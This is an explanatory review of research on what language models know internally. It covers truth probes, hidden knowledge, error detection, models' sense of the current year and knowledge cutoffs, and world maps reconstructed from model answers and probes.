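Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of four open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0 on negated statements, ranking true ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" below false ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together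 would make the same mistake. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, so Levinstein and Herrmann's objection applies only to some layers.

*Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that a probe trained to detect a model's errors on one task works on another only if the two need similar skills. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this more widely on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on facts about the world also worked on logic and on facts within fiction, but scored about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all these cases did well on each of them, so the states did contain the information. However, pushing the states along the most general "truth" direction made the model's answers slightly worse, so the model may make little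 use of the information the probe reads.

In another case, the information did become useful. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that probes could tell true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in six base models and their post-trained versions. Several base models still answered questions about these statements badly, and post-training fixed their answers.

### A definition of hidden knowledge

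Sorting single statements isn't enough to show that a model knows a fact, because it could register that one answer is wrong without having the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore compared all the plausible answers to the same question. Let $A$ be the set of correct answers, including different names for the same thing, and $B$ the set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method $S$ gives every answer a number. For a question $q$, the model's knowledge according to $S$ is

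$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\right]$$

$K_q$ is the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. The full definition averages $K_q$ over every wording of the question, and an average of 1 counts as perfect knowledge.

An external scoring method can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one can also use the model's internal states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a clearly higher average than every external method.

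Take the capital of Australia, with two correct answers, three incorrect ones and invented scores.

| Answer | Correct? | External score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | No | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Canberra | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Canberra, ACT | Yes | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Perth | No | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The two correct answers and three wrong ones form six pairs. The external score ranks both correct answers above Melbourne and Perth but below Sydney, so four pairs are in the right order and $K = 4/6 \approx 0.67$. The internal score also ranks "Canberra" above Sydney, which makes five pairs and $K = 5/6 \approx 0.83$. The relative gap is 25%, because five is 25% more than four. Neither score shows perfect knowledge, because each puts at least one pair in the wrong order.

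### What *Inside-Out* found

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these answers are hard to guess. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 1,000 more. In 64% of cases the samples didn't include the dataset's answer, so they added it.

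The three external scores were the model's probability of generating a candidate answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the model's internal states after the model had processed the question and the candidate answer.

The probe did better than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap in $K$ averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had never generated it in 1,000 samples. Under stricter conditions, which also ruled out any other wording of the right answer among the samples, the figure was 7.2%.

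One question asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
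| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

According to the probe, Gemma meets the definition of perfect knowledge of this fact. That is weaker than it sounds, because the definition depends only on the order of the probe's scores. The scores are meant as probabilities of being correct, and even "Volvo Buses" scores below 50%. "Volvo" scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group".

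Sampling more answers and picking the best one recovers little of this knowledge. On average, the models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, and adding the right answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

### How much the probe contributes

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and removed overlaps with the test. A linear probe can't learn who made the Volvo B58 from questions about other products, so that information must come from Gemma's states. But the probe did learn from the labels how to weight the numbers in those states, and Gemma itself may never weight them that way. The external scores weren't fitted to labels, so the comparison is uneven.

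The probe may also have learned to recognize the form of correct answers. In its training set, every correct answer matched the dataset's wording, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature. The correct answers added to the test came from the same dataset, so a preference for that wording would have helped the probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that when models wrote the conclusions of logical arguments, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness about as well as probes did, or better. None of the three external scores in *Inside-Out* measures an answer's visible form.

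Training the same probe on random labels is one way to check what it contributes. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), whose paper is also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, did this with eight open models, using questions the models had failed to answer correctly. They called an answer readable if its first token scored higher than those of up to eight wrong answers of the same type. Their probe could read the right answer in 27–31% of failures, compared with 10–15% for the version trained on random labels. Picking at random from nine answers would succeed 11% of the time, so the version trained on random labels did little better than chance, and the real probe had detected some information about the right answers.

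Ruscio and Thompson got similar results with a method that involves no training on answers. They applied the model's own final output step to its intermediate states, and could read the right answer in 23–42% of failures. This is good evidence that the apparent knowledge doesn't all come from training the probe. But only 10–16% of failures were readable by both methods and a third one, so which facts seem hidden depends heavily on the method used.

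The probe probably contributes more when it estimates numbers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics from a text model's internal states more accurately than the text model did in its written answers, especially for less common statistics. The linear model could estimate a region's unemployment rate from information in those states about the region's wealth and industries, even if the text model had never stored the rate. Probes for latitude and longitude may also be inferring locations from related information.

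### Could a better prompt bring out the same facts?

*Inside-Out* counts knowledge as hidden only when a method that reads the model's internal states beats every external method, but the study tried only three external methods, with one wording per question. Other prompts might have narrowed the gap. In WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues used thinking or a passage of context, without a probe, to draw out many facts that models otherwise failed to give.

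For each model, Ruscio and Thompson also found 18 to 45 questions that it answered correctly in one prompt format but not in another. When they copied the internal states from late in the successful run into the failed one, the model produced the right first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the states came from a different question.

Villuri and colleagues give an example of knowledge that only seemed to be hidden. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe nevertheless distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96.

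Most of that information was already in the model's output. The difference between its raw scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, because the lead of "yes" over "no" was usually larger for valid ones. But "yes" always scored higher, so the model never answered "no". Requiring a larger lead for a "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8B version of the model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the output scores' AUC.

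But this can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. A general tendency to say yes raises the scores of all the candidate answers without changing their order, so $K$ stays the same. In addition, Villuri and colleagues tested logic and simple spatial tasks rather than recall. Still, their result suggests a fairer version of *Inside-Out*, in which the model sees worked examples before judging the candidates. If the gap remained, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger.

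### Errors that look like recall

A probe for hidden knowledge tests whether a model's internal states contain the right answer when its output is wrong. Developers also want to use internal states to detect wrong answers, but this works well only for some kinds of error.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual statements. In their two examples of possible errors, a model gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city strongly linked to his name, or gives Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom it has no information.

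To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model predicts the answer, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The cut-off is strict, because some correct answers must also fall below their own average.

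Inside the model, associated errors closely resembled correct answers. In both, the subject's name strongly affected the later states. With unassociated errors, the states before the answer stayed similar from one question to the next, as if the name had made little difference. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the way they sorted the errors guarantees part of this pattern, but they found it again when they disturbed the states at the subject's name and at the last token, which they hadn't used for the sorting.

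They then tested several ways of telling errors from correct answers. The table gives the AUC for Llama.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the states at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the state just before the answer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

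The probes are good at detecting when Llama has little relevant knowledge, but page views predict this nearly as well and require no access to the model. For associated errors, even the best probe is only modestly better than chance.

An overall score would hide this weakness on associated errors. About 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, so a detector with an AUC of 0.93 on those and 0.69 on the rest would have an AUC of 0.89 across all errors. It would do worst on well-known subjects, because associated errors made up about 29% of all errors in the most popular group, compared with about 1% in the least popular group.

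Training a model to refuse runs into the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors, about the same share as for questions it had answered correctly (29.5%).

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether the answer is true. That seems right for the states they probed, which the model computes before it answers. The probe in *Inside-Out* used the states after a candidate answer and compared candidates for the same question. Those states could contain information about how well "Honolulu" answers a question about Obama's birthplace, even if the earlier states looked the same whether the model went on to answer "Honolulu" or "Chicago".

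A probe applied before the model answers also partly measures how hard the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) predicted whether one model would answer correctly by probing a different model given the same question. This generally worked about as well as probing the model itself. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Probing the model's own states had a consistent advantage, of about 5%, only on the remaining factual questions, and it had no such advantage in mathematics.

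Two other studies found similarly small gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal states to information from the output raised the AUC by 0.002 to 0.060. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), internal states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. The second paper points out that a model has to represent its decision to refuse, but doesn't have to represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world. For example, no probe could have read Spain's 2026 World Cup win from the states of a model trained before the final.

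## What year a model takes it to be and where its knowledge ends

A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final can't name the winner, and it may also answer as though the final were still to come. The year a model gives when asked, the year its grammar implies and the date its knowledge ends can all differ. So a chatbot that gives the current year as 2024 when it is 2026 may have knowledge of events in 2025, or very little knowledge of 2024.

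### The stated year and the implied year

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured the stated and implied years separately. Their associative test gives a model an unfinished sentence such as "In 1960 there", which it will probably continue with "was" or "were". After "In 2045 there", it will probably write "will". The researchers try each year in turn, and the associative current year, or implied year, is the first year $y$ for which

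$$P(\text{was, were} \mid \text{In } y \text{ there}) < P(\text{is, are, will} \mid \text{In } y \text{ there})$$

In an invented example, the past forms have 70% of the probability after "In 2022 there" and the other three words have 25%. After "In 2023 there", the shares are 40% and 55%, so the implied year is 2023.

The declarative test uses ten direct prompts for the current year, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averages the years in the answers. Base models get openings to complete, such as "Today, the year is".

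Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the year in which the training data ended by 0.85 years on average. That is a modest improvement on answering "2023" every time, which would have given an average error of 1.15 years, because the data ended in 2020 for five of the models and in 2023 for the other eight. The better evidence is that the test separated the two groups perfectly, with implied years of 2019 or 2020 for the older models and 2021 to 2024 for the newer ones. Eight implied years were too early and one was too late.

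The implied year depends on which tenses accompany each year in the training data. OLMo2 models go through two stages of pre-training, and the implied year of the 1-billion-parameter version rose from 2021 after the first stage to 2023 after the second. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted the verbs that follow "In [year] there" in samples of the training data. These counts gave an implied year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports that models form a reference point in time without being told to.

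The year the two OLMo2 models stated came from post-training. Before post-training, their answers averaged 2011 and 2016 and varied between prompts, and they gave the year they chose a probability of only about 6%. After its first step, both models answered 2023 to every prompt, with a probability of more than 50%.

To find out what had changed, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this training on the smaller model with altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they instead shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted by almost exactly that amount, even to 2223. Training the model to follow instructions therefore made its answers consistent, and the dates in the examples largely determined the year it gave.

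The year a model states and the year its verb tenses imply also seem to come from different computations. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers replaced one component of the internal state at the year's last token with the same component from a prompt about another year. This usually changed the verb tense to fit the other year, while replacing a randomly chosen component had no such effect. They also switched off parts of the network to see how the model produces the year it states, and found no consistent route to the answer. The parts that mattered varied with the wording, and often they acted on the first token of the prompt, even when that token had nothing to do with time. This evidence comes from a single model and four ways of asking for the date.

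### Putting a date in the prompt

Van Adrichem and colleagues then gave models the system prompt "The current year is", followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B trained on such prompts stated the given year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but its implied year matched in only 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030. The model could give 1988 as the current year and still write about 1995 in the past tense.

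Newer open models gave mixed results.

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Implied year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

A prompt can therefore change the implied year in some models. These figures may understate the effect because they count only exact matches. If the prompt said 2100 and a model's implied year went from 2024 to 2101, that would count as a failure.

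Editing the weights separated the two years more clearly. Edits aimed at the link between years and tenses brought OLMo2-1B's implied year to within six years of the target in all eight attempts, but left its stated year at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year moved it to the target but left the implied year between 2020 and 2023. This suggests that the two years don't come from one stored "current year", because changing it should have moved both.

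A model's explanation of where it got the date is even less reliable than the date it gives. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user told the model that it was 3 April 2025. Gemini's reply gave the date as 3 April 2024 and cited its "internal system clock and calendar data". As another user pointed out, a text model has no clock, so it can get the date only from the prompt or a tool. The day and month in Gemini's reply matched what the user had just typed.

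Even a model with fairly recent training data can be expected to give a year that is slightly out of date. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so that model's training data should contain very little text written in 2025, the year that Gemini 3 rejected when Karpathy told it the date.

### Facts that a model says it doesn't know

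Neither year shows which events a model knows about. That matters in finance, where people test a model by having it "predict" past prices or interest rates, because the test is worthless if the model already knows what happened. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. It covers monthly figures such as inflation and unemployment, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions.

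Each fact has four prompts. For the inflation rate in June 2023, which was 3.0%, the model chooses among 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.

| Prompt | Options |
|---|---|
| What was inflation in June 2023? | The four values |
| Recall the value from memory | Each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a guess after "I do not know this value" |
| Predict inflation in June 2023 | Each value twice, once as an outcome the model already knows and once as a prediction |
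| Assume that today is 31 May 2023, and predict inflation in June | The same eight options |

A model might do well by repeating the previous month's figure. For inflation in June 2023, the option nearest to May's 4.0% is 3.4%, which is wrong. Qian and colleagues counted a numerical fact towards the knowledge score only if repeating the previous figure would give the wrong answer, which excluded 47% of the numerical facts. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so for its decisions the researchers averaged the accuracy for increases, cuts and no change. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores a third. These controls left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

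A model may pick 3.0%, the correct value, in answer to the plain question but choose "I do not know this value" in the recall prompt. With a single fact, the correct answer could easily be luck, so the overall rates matter more.

| Model | Right | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it disclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
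| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |

GPT-5's outputs understated its knowledge, while the small Qwen model's outputs greatly overstated its own. The headline comparison for GPT-5, 76% of facts known against 38% claimed, somewhat exaggerates the gap because the first figure covers only the 1,340 controlled facts and the second covers all 2,226. Other figures in the paper imply that GPT-5's outputs claimed knowledge of about 45% of the controlled facts.

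The 61% also combines two very different periods. GPT-5's knowledge seemed to end in the third quarter of 2024. It was right on 75% of the facts it disclaimed up to then, and on 33% of those it disclaimed afterwards. If 33% is what it achieves by guessing, the share $k$ of the earlier disclaimed facts that it really had stored satisfies

$$k + (1-k) \times 0.33 = 0.75$$

so $k$ is about 0.63. GPT-5 apparently had some stored information about nearly two thirds of the facts from that period that it said it didn't know.

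Some of these disclaimers may still be true. GPT-5 said that it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct $55.51 from four options. It may have recognised the price without being able to produce it unaided, but FinDendro has no open questions that would test this. The gap between GPT-5's accuracy and what it claimed to know was largest where exact recall is hardest. It got 59% of share prices right but claimed to know 5% of them, whereas for the Federal Reserve's decisions its claims roughly matched its accuracy. Post-training may also have taught it to be cautious about exact figures.

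Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut its claims of knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The same instruction cut Llama 3.3's claims from 63% to zero and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's from 37% to 46%, again with almost no change in accuracy.

The fall in claims is reasonable. Nobody knew June's inflation rate on 31 May 2023, so a model answering as if it were that day should say that it doesn't know. But its answers should also be less accurate, since the latest figure available that day was April's 4.9%. For dates within its knowledge, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were right. For later dates, only 39% of its answers were right.

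A date in the prompt can lead a model to use its knowledge of what happened after that date. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave models real US economic data with the date changed by five and a half years and asked for predictions about the stock market. The models' pessimism tended to match the false date rather than the true one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap in pessimistic predictions between crisis months and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false date than by the true one. This effect appeared in all six of the newest models and in none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it.

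### Measuring a knowledge cutoff

Different ways of measuring where a model's knowledge ends can give very different dates. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured each model's perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023. Perplexity is a score that falls as the model gives the text a higher probability. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

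The Pythia models best matched Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the copy in their training data. RedPajama best matched versions from mid-2019, although its data included a copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in that data were versions from before 2023. New web crawls contain many old pages, and the filters that remove duplicates miss copies with small differences.

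This kind of effective cutoff shows which version of a page dominates the training data. A model can match the 2019 version best even if its training data also covers events in 2022. When van Adrichem and colleagues compared Cheng and colleagues' method with their own, it had an average error of 2.71 years. The comparison is a little unfair, because Cheng and colleagues weren't trying to find the last date in the data.

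In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge of events directly. They had a text model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict in advance. A typical question asks who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The model that drafted the questions also graded the answers, and the researchers used an algorithm to look for dates at which the scores dropped suddenly.

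FinDendro instead uses a threshold halfway between the accuracy of guessing and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. If a model got 67% right in those years, the threshold would be 47%. FinDendro takes the model's knowledge to end in the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold.

Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for all the Llama models in the next table.

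| Method | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 |
| Offers to recall the stock market's direction (Jia) | Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 |
| News questions (Pęzik and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | Drops in February and September 2023 |
| Claims to know economic facts (Qian and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | First quarter of 2023 |
| Verb tense (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 2022 |
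| Correct economic facts (Qian and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | Second quarter of 2021 |
| Best-matching Wikipedia version (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 |

The self-reported cutoff matches the one Meta gives, but it isn't independent evidence, because the standard prompt format for these models states the cutoff. A stated cutoff could also affect Jia's measure, which depends on how often a model attempts to recall an outcome. The outcomes that Llama 3.1 70B recalled were right in 68% of months, compared with about 50% by chance.

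The news questions have a similar problem. Llama 3.3 declined to answer 96% of the questions about events after September 2023, and a refusal gets the same low score as not knowing the answer. September might therefore be when the model stops answering, even if its knowledge includes some later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops may have gone through separate phases of training. That seems doubtful for the drop on 26 February 2023, since at least seven models from six companies have a drop on that date. A change in the questions, or in the web text that all the companies use, is a simpler explanation.

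FinDendro doesn't let models refuse to answer, but the cutoff it finds for Llama 3.3 still looks too early for the model's knowledge in general. Exact monthly figures are harder to recall than major news. Questions about Federal Reserve decisions also fall from 25% of the sample to 6% in 2021. Llama 3.3 got 32% of the monthly economic figures right, and its overall score implies roughly 55% on share prices and Federal Reserve decisions together. Part of the apparent fall in its knowledge could therefore come from harder questions.

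Models can also give outdated answers when the newer facts date from well before their cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo2 models about the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the Winter Olympics or the election of a German chancellor. The base models' training data ran to the end of 2023, but they gave the latest answer to only 4% of the prompts and a real but older one to 81%. After post-training, the models gave the latest answer 25% of the time and declined to answer 54%. If a chatbot names a former president or prime minister as the current one, that is therefore weak evidence of when its training data ends.

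### Asking a model for its cutoff

A model asked when its training data ends has to take the date from its prompt or from text in its training data, and that text may describe another model. Of the 23 models in LLMLagBench whose developers had published a cutoff, six gave the same month when asked, four of them Llama models, and the other 17 gave an earlier one. Grok 4's developer gives November 2024, and the model's scores on the benchmark's news questions began to drop that month, but its own answer was about a year earlier.

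OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff, almost three years before its published cutoff and two years before its measured one. GPT-3.5 had the same September 2021 cutoff and often mentioned it in replies. gpt-oss-120b may have learned the date from copies of those replies. GPT-5 gave October 2024, which is within a month of OpenAI's published date and close to where FinDendro found that the model's knowledge ended.

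Developers' published cutoff dates are more reliable, but they aren't exact limits either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the published date, and recommends using the release date as a safe upper limit for models whose weights don't change afterwards. Jia compared measured and published cutoffs for seven models and found that the measured cutoff was earlier than the published one for five models, the same for one and a month later for one. GPT-5.5's measured cutoff was June 2025, six months before the published date. Both findings can be true of the same model if its data includes a little text from the final months but not enough for reliable recall.

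When a deployed chatbot gives the correct year, the most likely reason is that its operator put the date in the prompt. A wrong year suggests that the date was missing or that the model didn't use it, and is little evidence of which facts the model has learned. A good way to test whether a model has learned about events in, say, March 2025 is to switch search off and ask about several unpredictable events from that month and the months on either side. Offering answer options as well would show whether the model has stored a fact even when it answers "I don't know".

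Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. The verb-tense test needs access to a model's output probabilities, and van Adrichem and colleagues ran it only on open models with up to 27 billion weights. GPT-5 is the strongest model in the FinDendro study, and Jia's tests include GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The dates apply only to the models tested. Self-reports in particular may have improved since, because developers can correct them with a few post-training examples or a line in the system prompt.

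## Maps of the world reconstructed from text models

A text model's knowledge of geography is easier to check in detail than its knowledge of the date, because anyone can compare thousands of its answers with an atlas. The model also doesn't have to draw anything, so there are none of the lettering and labelling errors that image generators make in maps.

### Asking about land and water

In August 2025, a blogger made world maps out of one-word answers from a wide range of text models. Most of the maps had a point every two degrees of latitude and longitude, which makes 180 × 90 = 16,200 points for the whole globe. For each point, the blogger gave the model the coordinates in a separate prompt and told it to reply only "Land" or "Water". The shade of the point on the map came from the probabilities of the two answers:

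$$P(\text{land}) = \frac{p_{\text{Land}}}{p_{\text{Land}} + p_{\text{Water}}}$$

If a model gives "Land" a probability of 0.60, "Water" 0.20 and other tokens the rest, the point gets 0.75.

Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities, and Google doesn't for most of its models. For those models, the blogger usually asked each question four times at temperature 1 and counted the answers, which gives a much rougher estimate. A model that gives "Land" a probability of 0.7 will answer "Land" all four times in 24% of cases, making it look certain. The graininess of a map from Claude or Gemini may therefore be partly due to the sampling, though using eight samples per point didn't smooth the map of one Gemini model.

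In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the maps improved with model size. The model with half a billion weights answered "Land" everywhere. The map from one three times as large had something in the northeast, and at 7 billion weights there were separate blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Australia are. Maps from larger versions had a recognisable Africa and South America. But a version trained for programming did much worse than the ordinary one, and Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion weights, did worse than the older Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.1 produced some of the sharpest maps. The blogger judged the maps by eye and chose not to compute scores.

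One Qwen map also had a large cross through the points where latitude and longitude were the same number. No coastline has that shape, so the model must have been responding to the digits.

### A general map or memorised coordinates

The blogger argued that the models contain a general map of the world. Few training documents are likely to include questions about whether a given pair of coordinates is on land. If a small model had only memorised the coordinates of cities, its map should have spikes of land around population centres, but the maps showed smooth, continent-sized ellipses.

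Some readers doubted this. One pointed out that coordinates are common in training text, because Wikipedia gives them for a huge number of places and public databases list many more. Another noted that coordinates are easy to interpolate, since if 12° E and 14° E are on land at some latitude, 13° E probably is too. This weakens the argument from smoothness, because a model that had memorised many cities and guessed that nearby points are alike would also produce smooth blobs. The ellipses rule out a list of separate entries, but not interpolation from memorised coordinates.

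Other readers thought the models had stored more geography than the maps showed. Someone who can sketch the world from memory may still not know whether 15° N, 12° E is on land. In 2023, one reader had asked GPT-4 to write code that drew individual countries, and some of the outlines suggested more geographical knowledge than the grid of questions did.

Withholding coordinates from the training data could show which of the two views is right. Suppose a developer removed every coordinate in and around Madagascar but kept descriptions such as "a large island about 400 kilometres off Mozambique". A model that only interpolated between coordinates would answer "Water" for points on the island or extend Africa eastwards, while a model that had combined the descriptions into a general map would put an island in roughly the right place.

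Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, showed that a model can build a map without seeing any coordinates. They invented 1,024 places in a 100-by-100-kilometre square and trained a small Qwen model on sentences giving the distance and direction between pairs of them. A probe could then read a place's position from the model's internal states with an average error of 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 before the training. But the training covered 80% of all pairs, so the model saw the distance from each place to about 800 others. When the training covered 40% of pairs, the error was 2.1 kilometres, and the descriptions were still far denser than anything in ordinary text.

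In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Airbnb listings to train three recent open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. They withheld whole areas of the cities, then tested the models on both the training locations and the withheld areas. Models that received the coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions they had seen. In the withheld areas, models did better when they received the location as a list of numbers designed to keep nearby places similar. Text does this badly because nearby coordinates can look very different. The latitudes 33.99° and 34.00°, for example, are about a kilometre apart but differ in three of their four digits. Typed coordinates may therefore be a poor way to draw on whatever map a model has, which supports the readers who thought that the land-or-water maps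 understated it.

### Reading latitude and longitude from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2 models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and recorded the internal state at the last token of each name. They fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the numbers in that state. On places not used to fit it, the probe for the 70-billion-weight model had an $R^2$ of 0.911, so it accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates.

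The probe could have achieved much of this without any map in the model. If the internal state contained only a yes-or-no signal for each country, the probe could learn that "in France" corresponds to about 46° N, 2° E and put every French place there. The geography would then come from the probe's training. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one country left out, then checked where the probes put that country's places. They did the same with American states and the boroughs of New York. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

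| Places | $R^2$ | Error, region included | Error, region left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |

When a country was left out of the probes' training data, the error for that country more than doubled but stayed well below chance level. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, because signals for larger regions, such as "in western Europe", could produce the same result. When a New York borough was left out, the probe performed close to chance.

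On a flat map, 179° E and 179° W are at opposite edges, although they are neighbours on the Earth. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) therefore fitted a probe to Llama-3-8B-Instruct that predicts a landmark's position in three dimensions. The average error was 535 miles in a straight line through the Earth, about the distance from Paris to Berlin. The plotted points form a globe, but in most countries, guessing the middle of the country for every landmark would give a smaller error. The test also left out about 7,000 landmarks whose country the model couldn't name. The result therefore adds little to the case against the explanation that such maps reflect only knowledge of each landmark's country.

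A commenter on that post suspected that very simple models would give a similar result, because places near each other tend to appear in the same texts. Earlier researchers had recovered rough relative positions from counts of words that appear together, though Gurnee and Tegmark note that this earlier work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

### Effects of instruction training and compression

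In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) compared written answers with probes for the 1,000 largest towns in mainland France. They tested 29 open models, many of them compressed to store each weight in fewer bits. The base version of Mistral Small, which has 24 billion weights, gave the best written answers, with an average error of 87 kilometres.

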